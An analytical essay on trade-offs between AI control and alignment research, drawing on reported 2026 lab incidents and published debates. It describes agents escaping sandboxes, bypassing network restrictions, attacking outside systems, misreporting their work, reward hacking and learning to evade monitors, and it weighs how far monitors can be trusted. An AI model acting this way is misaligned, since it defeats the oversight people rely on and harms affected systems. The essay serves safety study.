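After the break-in, engineers had to individually clear the halted runs that had code execution or internet tools, and more work soon joined the queue. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), tests of Astra, a model then in development, could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI therefore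 paused all Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's two-week pause, announced on August 18, applied only to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer-facing products continued. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

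OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures. Outside experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably took $4 million to $15 million of compute. That estimate excludes the delayed research, which may well have cost more.

### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment but did not say how many went to each. Much of the engineering went into isolating workloads and extending monitoring to more of them. OpenAI promised significantly more compute for monitoring models' written reasoning.

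The alignment work dealt with why the agents misbehaved. ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the incident, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. OpenAI is now making more use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task and permissions.

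A training environment for agents has to run in a sandbox, so the alignment researchers depended on the infrastructure engineers, who had a long list of other workloads to move.

### Whether alignment experiments had to wait

The July halt almost certainly delayed some alignment experiments. It applied to runs regardless of their purpose, and many experiments on agents need to execute code. On August 18, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety and alignment workloads to the secured environments first. It would have had little reason to prioritize those workloads if none of them were waiting.

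Going first can save a lot of time. Suppose engineers have 100 paused workloads to move, 20 of which are for safety and alignment, and they can move ten a week. In random order, the average wait is five weeks. If the 20 go first, they wait one week on average and the other 80 wait six. This saves the safety and alignment teams an average of four weeks and delays everyone else by an average of one.

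OpenAI hasn't published how long its alignment workloads waited. Work that needed neither tools nor the newest models could presumably continue. OpenAI also had a reason to hurry the alignment evaluations holding up its largest planned reinforcement learning run, because capability researchers wanted that run.

Researchers can also avoid the queue by simulating the tools. In August, Anthropic described deliberately training a model on 80 flawed environments that had let models earn rewards by cheating. It then tested the model in scenarios based on the summer's incidents, where a language model made up the result of every action. The misaligned model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Such tests can continue while real sandboxes are closed, although a model may behave differently if it notices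 that the results are made up.

### The September pause

The next pause allowed fewer exceptions. It followed the September 20 incident described earlier, in which an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until October 1. This included alignment evaluations of those models, so higher priority in the queue would not have kept them running.

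OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it kept going despite the monitors' quick alert. Staff were then unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Control Room, introduced in November, should make stopping a job much faster, but somebody still has to decide which alerts warrant a stop.

OpenAI responded to the incident mainly with control measures, adding blocking controls at two independent layers and doing more red-teaming. It reported no change to the training signal, which already penalised what the agent had done, but it decided not to resume training that model. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

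OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes a "vast amount" of computing power used to run agents that looked for weaknesses in the training environment. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that OpenAI had kept connected for purposes such as logging. OpenAI's alignment researchers, like its capability researchers, can no longer train frontier agents on the live web.

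### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI then turned some of these emergency measures into standing requirements. Under its September guidelines, a lab should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines apply only to such runs, not to internal or external deployment. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that would block further progress, so an alignment measurement could delay a run just as a sandbox flaw can.

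By November, every research workload that ran agents needed an approved safety case, according to Raj. That includes alignment experiments with agents. If approval took two days of a researcher's time, for example, it would use 20% of the working days in a two-week project but less than 2% of those in a six-month one. The requirement would burden small exploratory studies most, unless OpenAI lets many similar experiments share a safety case.

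OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it reaches customers. It relies heavily on sandboxing during research, then puts more emphasis on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. Control work therefore comes first in the engineering queue, because frontier training can't start until the sandboxes are ready. Alignment matters more in deciding whether a model leaves the research environment.

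OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in September the model failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it also fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation. OpenAI scrapped the release shortly before its developer conference, which is good evidence that alignment can take priority over a launch date.

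| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | Containment and monitoring | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Research runs with code execution or internet tools | Stronger isolation and case-by-case checks | Faster work on alignment training |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Red-teaming and wider monitoring | Smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment |
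| September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | New blocking controls and more red-teaming | No change reported |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No change reported | Model fell short on staying in scope and reporting its work |

### Anthropic's smaller pauses

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's because its safeguards prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require one. But that summer Anthropic had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, along with outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones.

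Anthropic used the time to build a classifier that recognises attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Engineers adapted it for training in a way that would not reward models for evading it. They also moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside evaluators also had to wait, because Anthropic resumed their tests only under new isolation and monitoring rules.

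Anthropic had made larger changes in the spring. Its teams were creating training environments faster than its systems could check them, and some environments rewarded cheating. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and asked their builders to test and repair them. The review flagged more than 10% of the environments. This alignment work held up everyone who wanted to change an environment, including capability researchers.

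Also in April, Anthropic's security team began leading a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

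Anthropic's security effort is the clearest evidence that a lab can staff such a large project without taking many people from alignment. Anthropic says it drew staff from product, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and doesn't mention alignment teams. However, moving people out of reinforcement learning may still have slowed alignment, because the two teams work together to improve training environments.

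### Commercial reasons to delay or not

A lab has a commercial reason to fund alignment research that improves its products. Customers want an agent that describes its work truthfully and leaves files alone when told to, so the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were also product faults. Anthropic's spring review shows a similar overlap. Some of the flagged environments contained broken tasks, which waste training even when they do not teach a model to cheat.

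Customers also want an agent that doesn't give up. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying "there's a trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A company that trained only for what customers notice might accept some overreach in return for more finished work. It would have even less commercial reason to study a model that behaves well with customers but might behave badly in rare, high-stakes situations.

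Control has a more obvious cost, including the monitoring compute that OpenAI has chosen not to bill to customers. But safeguards can also allow a lab to keep working. OpenAI had to close a gap in its network before it could resume training, and Anthropic cited its safeguards as a reason not to pause. Capability researchers therefore have a reason to want containment work finished quickly, even if they doubt that models will scheme.

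Competition from rivals can weaken the case for both control and alignment research. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's framework allows looser requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for stock market listings in August 2026, according to The Next Web. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's slowdown was genuine, but said its future would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Verification is a particular problem for alignment researchers because a safety team can't promise managers that another month of training will make a model trustworthy, whereas it can show them that a gap in a network is closed.

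Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not make that decision. An outside decision-maker would need evidence that outsiders can check, which could favour control over alignment unless alignment evaluations become much more convincing.

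### What regulators ask to see

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes similar duties, but with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

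These rules do support control work. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also addresses this risk. A lab can respond with measures that are easy to specify. OpenAI, for example, can state how long Control Room takes to stop a job, and an auditor can test that claim. It is much harder to set a pass mark for "stronger evidence of aligned behavior."

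The rules don't direct labs to prefer control. The EU code's examples of safety measures include changing a model's behaviour through training as well as monitoring its inputs and outputs. A lab can also document alignment evaluations and give outsiders the results. Control has an advantage mostly because auditors can check it more easily, and that advantage would shrink if alignment tests became more reliable.

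A safeguard can also be easy to specify but ineffective. OpenAI's safety case for the September training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Both assumptions were clear enough to show a regulator, but the first was wrong, and a regulator who checked only that the restrictions existed would have missed the error.

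Duties to report incidents may give labs mixed incentives to invest in monitoring, because better monitoring helps a lab meet reporting deadlines but also finds more incidents to report. A lab that cared only about its public record might prefer to monitor less. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting minimum monitoring coverage as well as reporting deadlines.

### Which team gets the stronger people

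Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that a lab should put its stronger safety team on control and its weaker team on making sure that the models about to be trained and deployed were not scheming. They thought the quality of the control work would make more difference to risks from powerful AI over the following eight years.

Putting a lab's stronger team on control can reduce risk more than putting it on alignment. For example, suppose a weak alignment team leaves an 18% chance that the model schemes and a strong one leaves 15%, while a weak control team leaves a 30% chance that a scheming model causes a catastrophe and a strong one leaves 10%. The total risk is then 1.8% (18% × 10%) with the strong team on control and 4.5% (15% × 30%) with it on alignment.

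If the strong team could reduce the chance of scheming to 5%, the total risk would be 5% × 30%, or 1.5%, and the lab should assign that team to alignment instead. The stronger team should do whichever job would suffer proportionally more if the weaker team did it.

OpenAI's experience mostly supports putting the stronger team on control when time is short. Engineers could close the September gap within days, although the existing training signal had not prevented the behaviour. Many of the alignment improvements prompted by the Hugging Face incident were going into the next generation of models. But some changes to behaviour are quick. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The same measures might have less effect on a scheming model.

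Shah objected that dividing the work between two teams suits a deployment plan better than it suits research. Greenblatt then limited the argument to a lab that expects dangerously powerful AI within about a year, with that year falling before 2032. Greenblatt also extended the argument to research aimed at a specific application, but said some useful work, such as making AI systems better at helping with alignment research, fits neither team's job.

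That is a sensible limit. In August 2026 OpenAI had particular models to train and sandboxes that had already failed, so its best infrastructure engineers should have worked on containment. That does not mean its best reward-model researcher should have joined them, or that a researcher choosing a subject for the next three years should choose control. A lab that expects dangerous AI next year could still apply the argument to a few versatile leaders, because their choice of project affects everyone working under them.

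Some of those leaders may no longer be available. Several senior alignment staff had left OpenAI by August, according to The Next Web, just as the company began to require more evidence of alignment. Their departures would make it harder to build a strong alignment team even if managers wanted one, but they don't show that alignment had low priority.

A decision not to release a model changes the priorities again. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under that policy, alignment researchers would face less pressure from launch dates, but the lab would also lose the final review that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Containment and monitoring would need high priority for as long as employees used such models as agents.

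## How progress in one changes the value of the other

A lab that prioritizes containment for a year also changes the value of alignment research at the end of that year, partly because the risk of harm is the chance that a model attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. In the earlier example, a model has a 10% chance of attempting harm and a 20% chance of succeeding if it tries. Safeguards that cut the chance of success to 15% lower the risk by half a percentage point. If alignment research had already halved the chance of an attempt, the same safeguards would lower the risk by only a quarter of a point.

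This calculation implies that progress in either field makes the other less valuable, but it assumes the two chances are independent, and they aren't. Monitoring gives alignment researchers material to work on, and a model's habits affect how well a monitor works. Safeguards may also influence what later models learn and what managers are willing to deploy.

### Incidents that become tests

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, while this one often kept trying. In one case it was instructed to post its results from a public benchmark only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's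 instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them there. In another case it tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted.

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. The company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. After OpenAI trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer.

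OpenAI reports that improving performance on the incident-derived evaluations led to safer behaviour in later use. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of safeguards in the following weeks. This is the most direct evidence that control can make alignment research more productive, since monitored use revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. But OpenAI gives no rates. It also changed the training, the monitoring and what users could see of a session at about the same time, so the new tests may explain only part of the improvement.

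After discovering that its models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of those incidents. One is a security exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

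As well as writing tests from the recorded trajectories, researchers restarted the models from points midway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue, whereas Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself in the real incident but kept attacking in most of the reruns. The good outcome may therefore have been luck, and Anthropic could not have learned this without a full record.

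A safeguard that stops a model early leaves researchers less behavior to study. The recorded runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, but Anthropic's new classifier ends a task at the first serious attempt to escape. Researchers can continue the task in a simulation, but in Anthropic's recreated scenario, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

Training could also teach a model to pass the new tests and little else, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail scenario. OpenAI answers that behaviour improved in real use. Anthropic answers that adding more alignment environments to training reduced biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) on an evaluation it had kept out of training. Both results are better evidence than a higher score on the incident tests.

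### Fewer real alerts and less damage

A model that stays within its permissions gives reviewers less to investigate. How much time this saves depends on which cases take up their week now. In the earlier example, 45 of 50 flagged trajectories took half an hour each and the other five took 20 hours each. If the five long cases are real problems and better training halves their number, reviewers save 50 of their 122.5 hours. If the long cases are mostly false alarms, a better-behaved model saves them very little time, and the lab would do better to improve the monitor.

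The saving in reviewers' hours is still an inference, because no lab has published those hours before and after an improvement in its models. The drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's test suggests the saving could be large, though rates in ordinary work are probably much lower.

Fewer real alerts may also make the remaining ones easier to miss. Suppose five of the 50 weekly flags are real, and alignment research reduces them to one every two weeks without affecting the 45 false alarms. Reviewers would then read 90 false alarms for every real problem and might come to expect every flag to be false. Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use for too long. A lab should probably use part of any time it saves to review dismissed flags a second time.

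Monitoring limits the damage a partly aligned model can do. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers in one of its coding products would have blocked two. This test of the live monitors was as easy as OpenAI's replay of the July incident. Even so, a safeguard that blocks most such actions is very valuable while the newest models still attempt them 30% of the time when provoked.

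Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, did less well and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic regards that reasoning as biased, and such bias is a fault in the model's alignment. If training can make a model weigh evidence more fairly, the model should become easier to monitor as well as less likely to attack. Progress in alignment would then raise the value of a control measure, contrary to what the simple multiplication implies.

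### Training on a monitor or holding it back

A fall in alerts can also mean that a model has learned to avoid the monitor. This is a serious possibility when the lab trains the model on the monitor's verdicts. Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) that giving the verdicts more influence over training suppressed bad behaviour better, but models also learned to evade the monitor more often. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites five earlier papers for the same general concern.

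A lab has to decide whether a detector is more useful for training the model or for monitoring it. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions in a month and a monitor catches 90% of them, so one goes undetected. The lab then trains the agent on the monitor's verdicts, which halves the attempts to five but lowers the share caught to 70%. Undetected attempts rise to 1.5 a month, but the lab would only see its flags drop from 9 to 3.5 and might well conclude that the training had worked.

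Training on the monitor reduces undetected attempts only if the number of attempts falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. In the example, attempts halved and the miss rate tripled. The lab can't check this from the monitor's own output, so it needs separate evidence, such as another monitor kept out of training or a careful human reading of a random sample.

Keeping a second monitor in reserve is a sensible compromise, but overuse can make that monitor less reliable too. If researchers try ten versions of a training run and keep the one that the reserve monitor flags least, they may be choosing a model whose bad behavior the monitor misses. The reserve monitor is most useful when researchers consult it rarely and treat a bad result as a reason to investigate.

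Anthropic faced this choice when it adapted its escape classifier for training. It says it modified the classifier "to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring", but its August account doesn't explain the modification or report a test of it. The account is therefore evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but not that it has solved it.

A developer can also use a flag to repair whatever taught the model to misbehave. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model. This takes far more compute and staff time than adding a penalty, but it doesn't reward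 the model for looking innocent to the monitor.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides good evidence against an absolute ban on training with detectors. The researchers trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters using probes for harmfulness or dishonesty as the only alignment signal. Fixed probes failed because the models soon learned to satisfy them while keeping the unwanted behaviour. When the probes were updated as the model changed, harmful answers fell and honesty improved. A freshly trained probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as in the original model.

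The models did not always learn what the training was meant to teach. One model trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused dangerous requests and often reinterpreted them as harmless ones. When asked how to make a bomb, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish. The result is safe, but it would be hard to say that the model has better values.

Updating a probe also requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour. A lab can collect many harmful answers and lies, but it may have no examples of the kind of scheming it most fears. For now, it seems reasonable for a lab to train on frequently updated detectors of common faults and to keep the monitors it relies on to prevent a catastrophe out of training. If the probe results hold for frontier models, labs could safely use more of their detectors for alignment.

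### Whether distrust shapes later models

Some supporters of alignment research worry that control could make models less aligned by treating them as enemies. Labs publish research that describes their models as untrusted, people discuss it online, and the next generation of models trains on this text during pretraining. Those models may learn that an AI assistant is the kind of character that developers have to contain, and they might then act like that character when they have an opportunity to defect.

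Experiments support parts of this argument. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios, only some of which resembled the documents they had added.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
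|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about bad AIs made the model more misaligned, but only by six points and only in scenarios similar to those in the documents. In the main experiment the increase disappeared after post-training, and the model trained on the extra documents ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. But some of the increase lasted when Tice and colleagues added such documents late in pretraining. The models were small, the scenarios offered only two choices, and the post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that frontier labs use.

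Other studies make the mechanism more plausible. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on text that only discusses Claude's tendency to cheat for reward can increase or decrease a model's own cheating. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that an assistant inherits traits from characters in its pretraining data, and that later training can erode values introduced only at the end.

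None of these experiments tested text about control. A document in which an AI deceives its developers differs from one in which developers check the work of an AI that may be honest. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by adding documents about such checks to a training run like those of Tice and colleagues, and measuring the model before and after post-training.

Sceptics reply that a model easily swayed by what people write about it would be too fragile to be useful. Developers have a commercial reason to make an assistant's behaviour stable, and they train that behaviour fairly directly. Any villainous behaviour that survived this training might also be theatrical and easy to catch. Others answer that the model need not be fragile, because a model playing a very capable character who is secretly trying to escape could do well on every training task, and might play the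 part competently. Models that keep learning after release could also drift in ways that the original training did not prevent.

The reply seems to defeat the argument as a reason for doing less control work. The six-point effect is small compared with the 36-point improvement from positive documents, so a worried lab could add such documents and keep its monitors. It could also tell its models honestly why it monitors them, and avoid describing them as enemies without evidence. News reports of AI agents breaking into companies probably reinforce the image of AI as a villain more than papers on monitoring do, and better control would lead to fewer such reports.

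### Whether control removes warning signs

Another worry is that partly effective control could make people complacent. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, Kulveit argues, control prevents the moderately serious incidents that would have alarmed the public, but fails against the most capable models. Kulveit thinks society already resists takeover in many ways and would have stopped most of the weaker AIs without control, and that the scare would have been useful.

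Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back floods that come every ten years or less, but not a fifty-year flood. Because the river seems calm, people build houses beside it and lose more when the large flood arrives. A near miss inside a lab would not have the same effect as a public accident, because the company would have a strong incentive to announce that its safety systems had worked as designed. Kulveit gives the example of aviation, which became safer through public regulation only after people had died.

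Ryan Greenblatt agrees that the concern is plausible but doubts that it makes control harmful overall. Greenblatt thinks a scheming AI's best options include sabotaging research and running unmonitored copies of itself inside the company. Outsiders would not notice either of these, so without control there may be no warning. A useful public scare would require an AI strong enough to escape and cause obvious damage but too weak to have much chance of taking over, and Greenblatt thinks such an AI would usually wait. Control can also prevent some disasters, whether or not the public would have learned from them.

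Kulveit replied that concealment is difficult even for clever systems, and expected a fairly smooth range of accidents from small to catastrophic. Kulveit also asked whether any lab would really shut down after catching its own model committing sabotage. Greenblatt asked about releasing the weights of a highly autonomous AI so that anyone could run it, which Kulveit should prefer to an escape if people learn so much from visible harm. Greenblatt thought there was a coherent case for such a release, but expected it to kill a great many people and make slowing down unworkable. Kulveit denied wanting anyone to create accidents deliberately.

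In the 2026 incidents, models caused visible, moderately serious harm well short of takeover, as Kulveit expected. Anthropic says the incidents increased discussion of slowing frontier development, and that some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for coordination. But the models were acting recklessly to finish a task, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its own cases, so the incidents provide little evidence about when a scheming model would choose to act.

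These incidents also show how much public warnings can depend on monitoring records. Anthropic found its models' intrusions only in stored transcripts, and identified the fourth while collecting material for METR. With poorer records, some might never have become public. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident its monitors had caught, which answers part of Kulveit's question about labs, although the Hugging Face break-in had already put the company under pressure.

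Kulveit's strongest point is that the public may not hear about near misses. The sensible remedy is to require labs to disclose serious misbehavior that their safeguards stop, with enough detail for outsiders to judge how bad it could have been. Leaving models unmonitored in the hope that an accident will warn the public without causing a catastrophe would be much riskier.

### Whether control speeds up deployment

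Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised another objection in the comments on Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* (2024). Dai argued that better control makes AI more economically useful, which speeds up the race between companies and makes a pause harder to arrange. Another commenter complained that people who start thinking about control mostly come up with new commercial applications.

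Greenblatt divided Dai's concern into three parts:

- **Acceleration.** Greenblatt was very sceptical that additional control research would bring powerful AI much closer, for example by six months out of five years. Even if everyone who might do control research worked on capabilities instead, the acceleration might be about 5%, and control research should cause far less.
- **False comfort.** A company might see that control works today and wrongly assume it will work on much stronger models. Greenblatt thought such a company would have found another excuse to continue, but agreed that this is a reason to put better evaluations ahead of better safeguards.
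- **Warning signs.** Nobody can know in advance that an uncontrolled AI will give a warning instead of taking over.

Greenblatt also conceded that control would increase deployment if models schemed so obviously that nobody could use them productively without safeguards. Control might gain time in other ways, by making it easier for a company to stall and by helping people understand the risks better.

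OpenAI's long-running model is a mild version of the case Greenblatt conceded, since new safeguards helped bring it back into use, though retraining helped too. The episode shows that safety work can determine when a particular model returns to use, but not that control sped up AI development as a whole.

Dai later generalized the argument to cover both fields in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), which calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI until someone solves it. Solving such a problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't notice. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little or even negative value, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

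This version gives no general reason to prefer alignment research to control. Training a model to stay within its permissions removes an obvious obstacle to release, just as a better sandbox does. Research on whether values generalize to untested situations addresses a less obvious problem, so Dai's argument favours it over both. Monitoring can make a model easier to deploy by blocking some of its actions, but it can also record a pattern of recklessness and so turn an obscure alignment problem into one that executives have to discuss.

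Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders would halt for legible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work over visible failures and restart it after making repairs, which somewhat supports Dai's view that leaders would halt. But those pauses were short and mostly partial, so they only modestly support the idea that an unsolved problem would hold back deployment for years.

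### Which effects researchers have measured

Labs and researchers have measured parts of the first three interactions, though often in their own tests or on small models. The claims that control harms alignment or makes a pause less likely still depend mostly on argument.

| Interaction | Measured so far | Still argued or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents become alignment tests | Lower rates of harmful action in newer Claude models; OpenAI reports safer later use without giving rates | How much of the improvement came from the new tests |
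| Better models need less review, and monitors limit their harm | Which safeguards would have blocked Anthropic's incidents | Reviewers' hours saved |
| Training on a monitor weakens it | The trade-off in small models, and an exception with continuously updated probes | Whether either result holds for a frontier model that schemes |
| Distrust shapes later models | Effects of text about good and bad AIs | Any effect of text about control |
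| Control removes warning signs | None | Whether the public would respond better to accidents than to disclosed near misses |
| Control speeds up deployment | None, though OpenAI restored access to one model after adding safeguards and retraining it | Any effect on the overall pace of AI or the chance of a pause |

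## How to divide the contested effort

A lab or funder should keep moving effort between control and alignment until one more unit of effort would reduce risk by the same amount in either field. Mark Xu started from this rule in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, and most later arguments about ratios can be framed in terms of it. For illustration, if one more control researcher would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points and one more alignment researcher by 0.01, control should get the next person, even if alignment matters more overall. As control grows, researchers use up its best projects and the gap closes.

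John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, objected that Xu had called control tractable and neglected but hadn't claimed it was important. In Wentworth's view, work that doesn't relieve a bottleneck is roughly useless, so a thousand people who each have a small chance of solving the main problem do more good than a thousand making steady progress on something else. Xu replied that people should work where extra effort lowers risk fastest, and that nobody can yet reliably predict where the bottlenecks will be.

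This objection doesn't refute the rule. If control relieves no bottleneck, another control researcher would add almost no value, and following the rule would mean assigning nobody to control. Xu and Wentworth disagree about the share of total risk that control can reduce.

### Xu's even split

Xu guessed that control and alignment research would have equal marginal value if the post's readers were split about 50/50 between them. Xu also thought that an alignment researcher in that group had about a 45% chance of doing more good by switching to control. These figures would fit, for example, a starting ratio of ten alignment researchers to one control researcher, since moving 4.5 of the ten would leave 5.5 on each side.

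Xu mainly argues that control is easier to make progress on. Control researchers can borrow from existing defences against disloyal employees. They can also work through plausible scenarios without first settling what deception is or how likely it is. If they succeed, security professionals can judge the result, whereas alignment has no comparable outside profession. Redwood Research had also argued that control was a much more tractable way than alignment to reduce near-term risk from scheming.

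These are good reasons to move some people into a small field, but they don't show that half is the right share. We can't infer much from easy early progress about what the hundredth researcher would add. For example, the nine person-weeks of outside red-teaming at Anthropic and OpenAI were very productive partly because so few people had tried it before.

The arguments also apply better to some control work than to the rest. One reply to Xu noted that the case for tractability is much weaker for methods that examine a model's internals. Greenblatt suggested that the narrower kind of control, which treats the model as a black box, should make up about 20% of all AI safety work and perhaps 30% of safety work at labs. Shah also wanted more effort on control but thought Xu's recommendation was too strong.

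### Wentworth's case that control misses most of the risk

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth divides the future into two stages. The first brings early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as a person and can greatly speed up research. The second brings superintelligence, a far more capable AI that nobody yet knows how to align. Control research deals with deliberate subversion by the early AI. Wentworth accepts that such an AI might have a 2% to 20% chance of scheming successfully, but thinks most of the danger comes later.

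In what Wentworth considers the most typical path to disaster, a lab asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks right but is wrong. The lab believes it has an answer, builds the superintelligence and discovers the mistake too late. Nobody has to be malicious, including the AI, which may have learned to give researchers arguments they find convincing. Asking it to criticise its own proposal might only produce more convincing mistakes, and establishing that the AI isn't scheming would not show that the proposal works.

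There is now some evidence that AI can do poor safety research without scheming. GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance, described earlier, seems to be one example, though OpenAI's researchers eventually noticed it. Wentworth fears work whose faults nobody notices.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The best of these methods outperformed methods devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained for, to audits using longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results, according to Anthropic.

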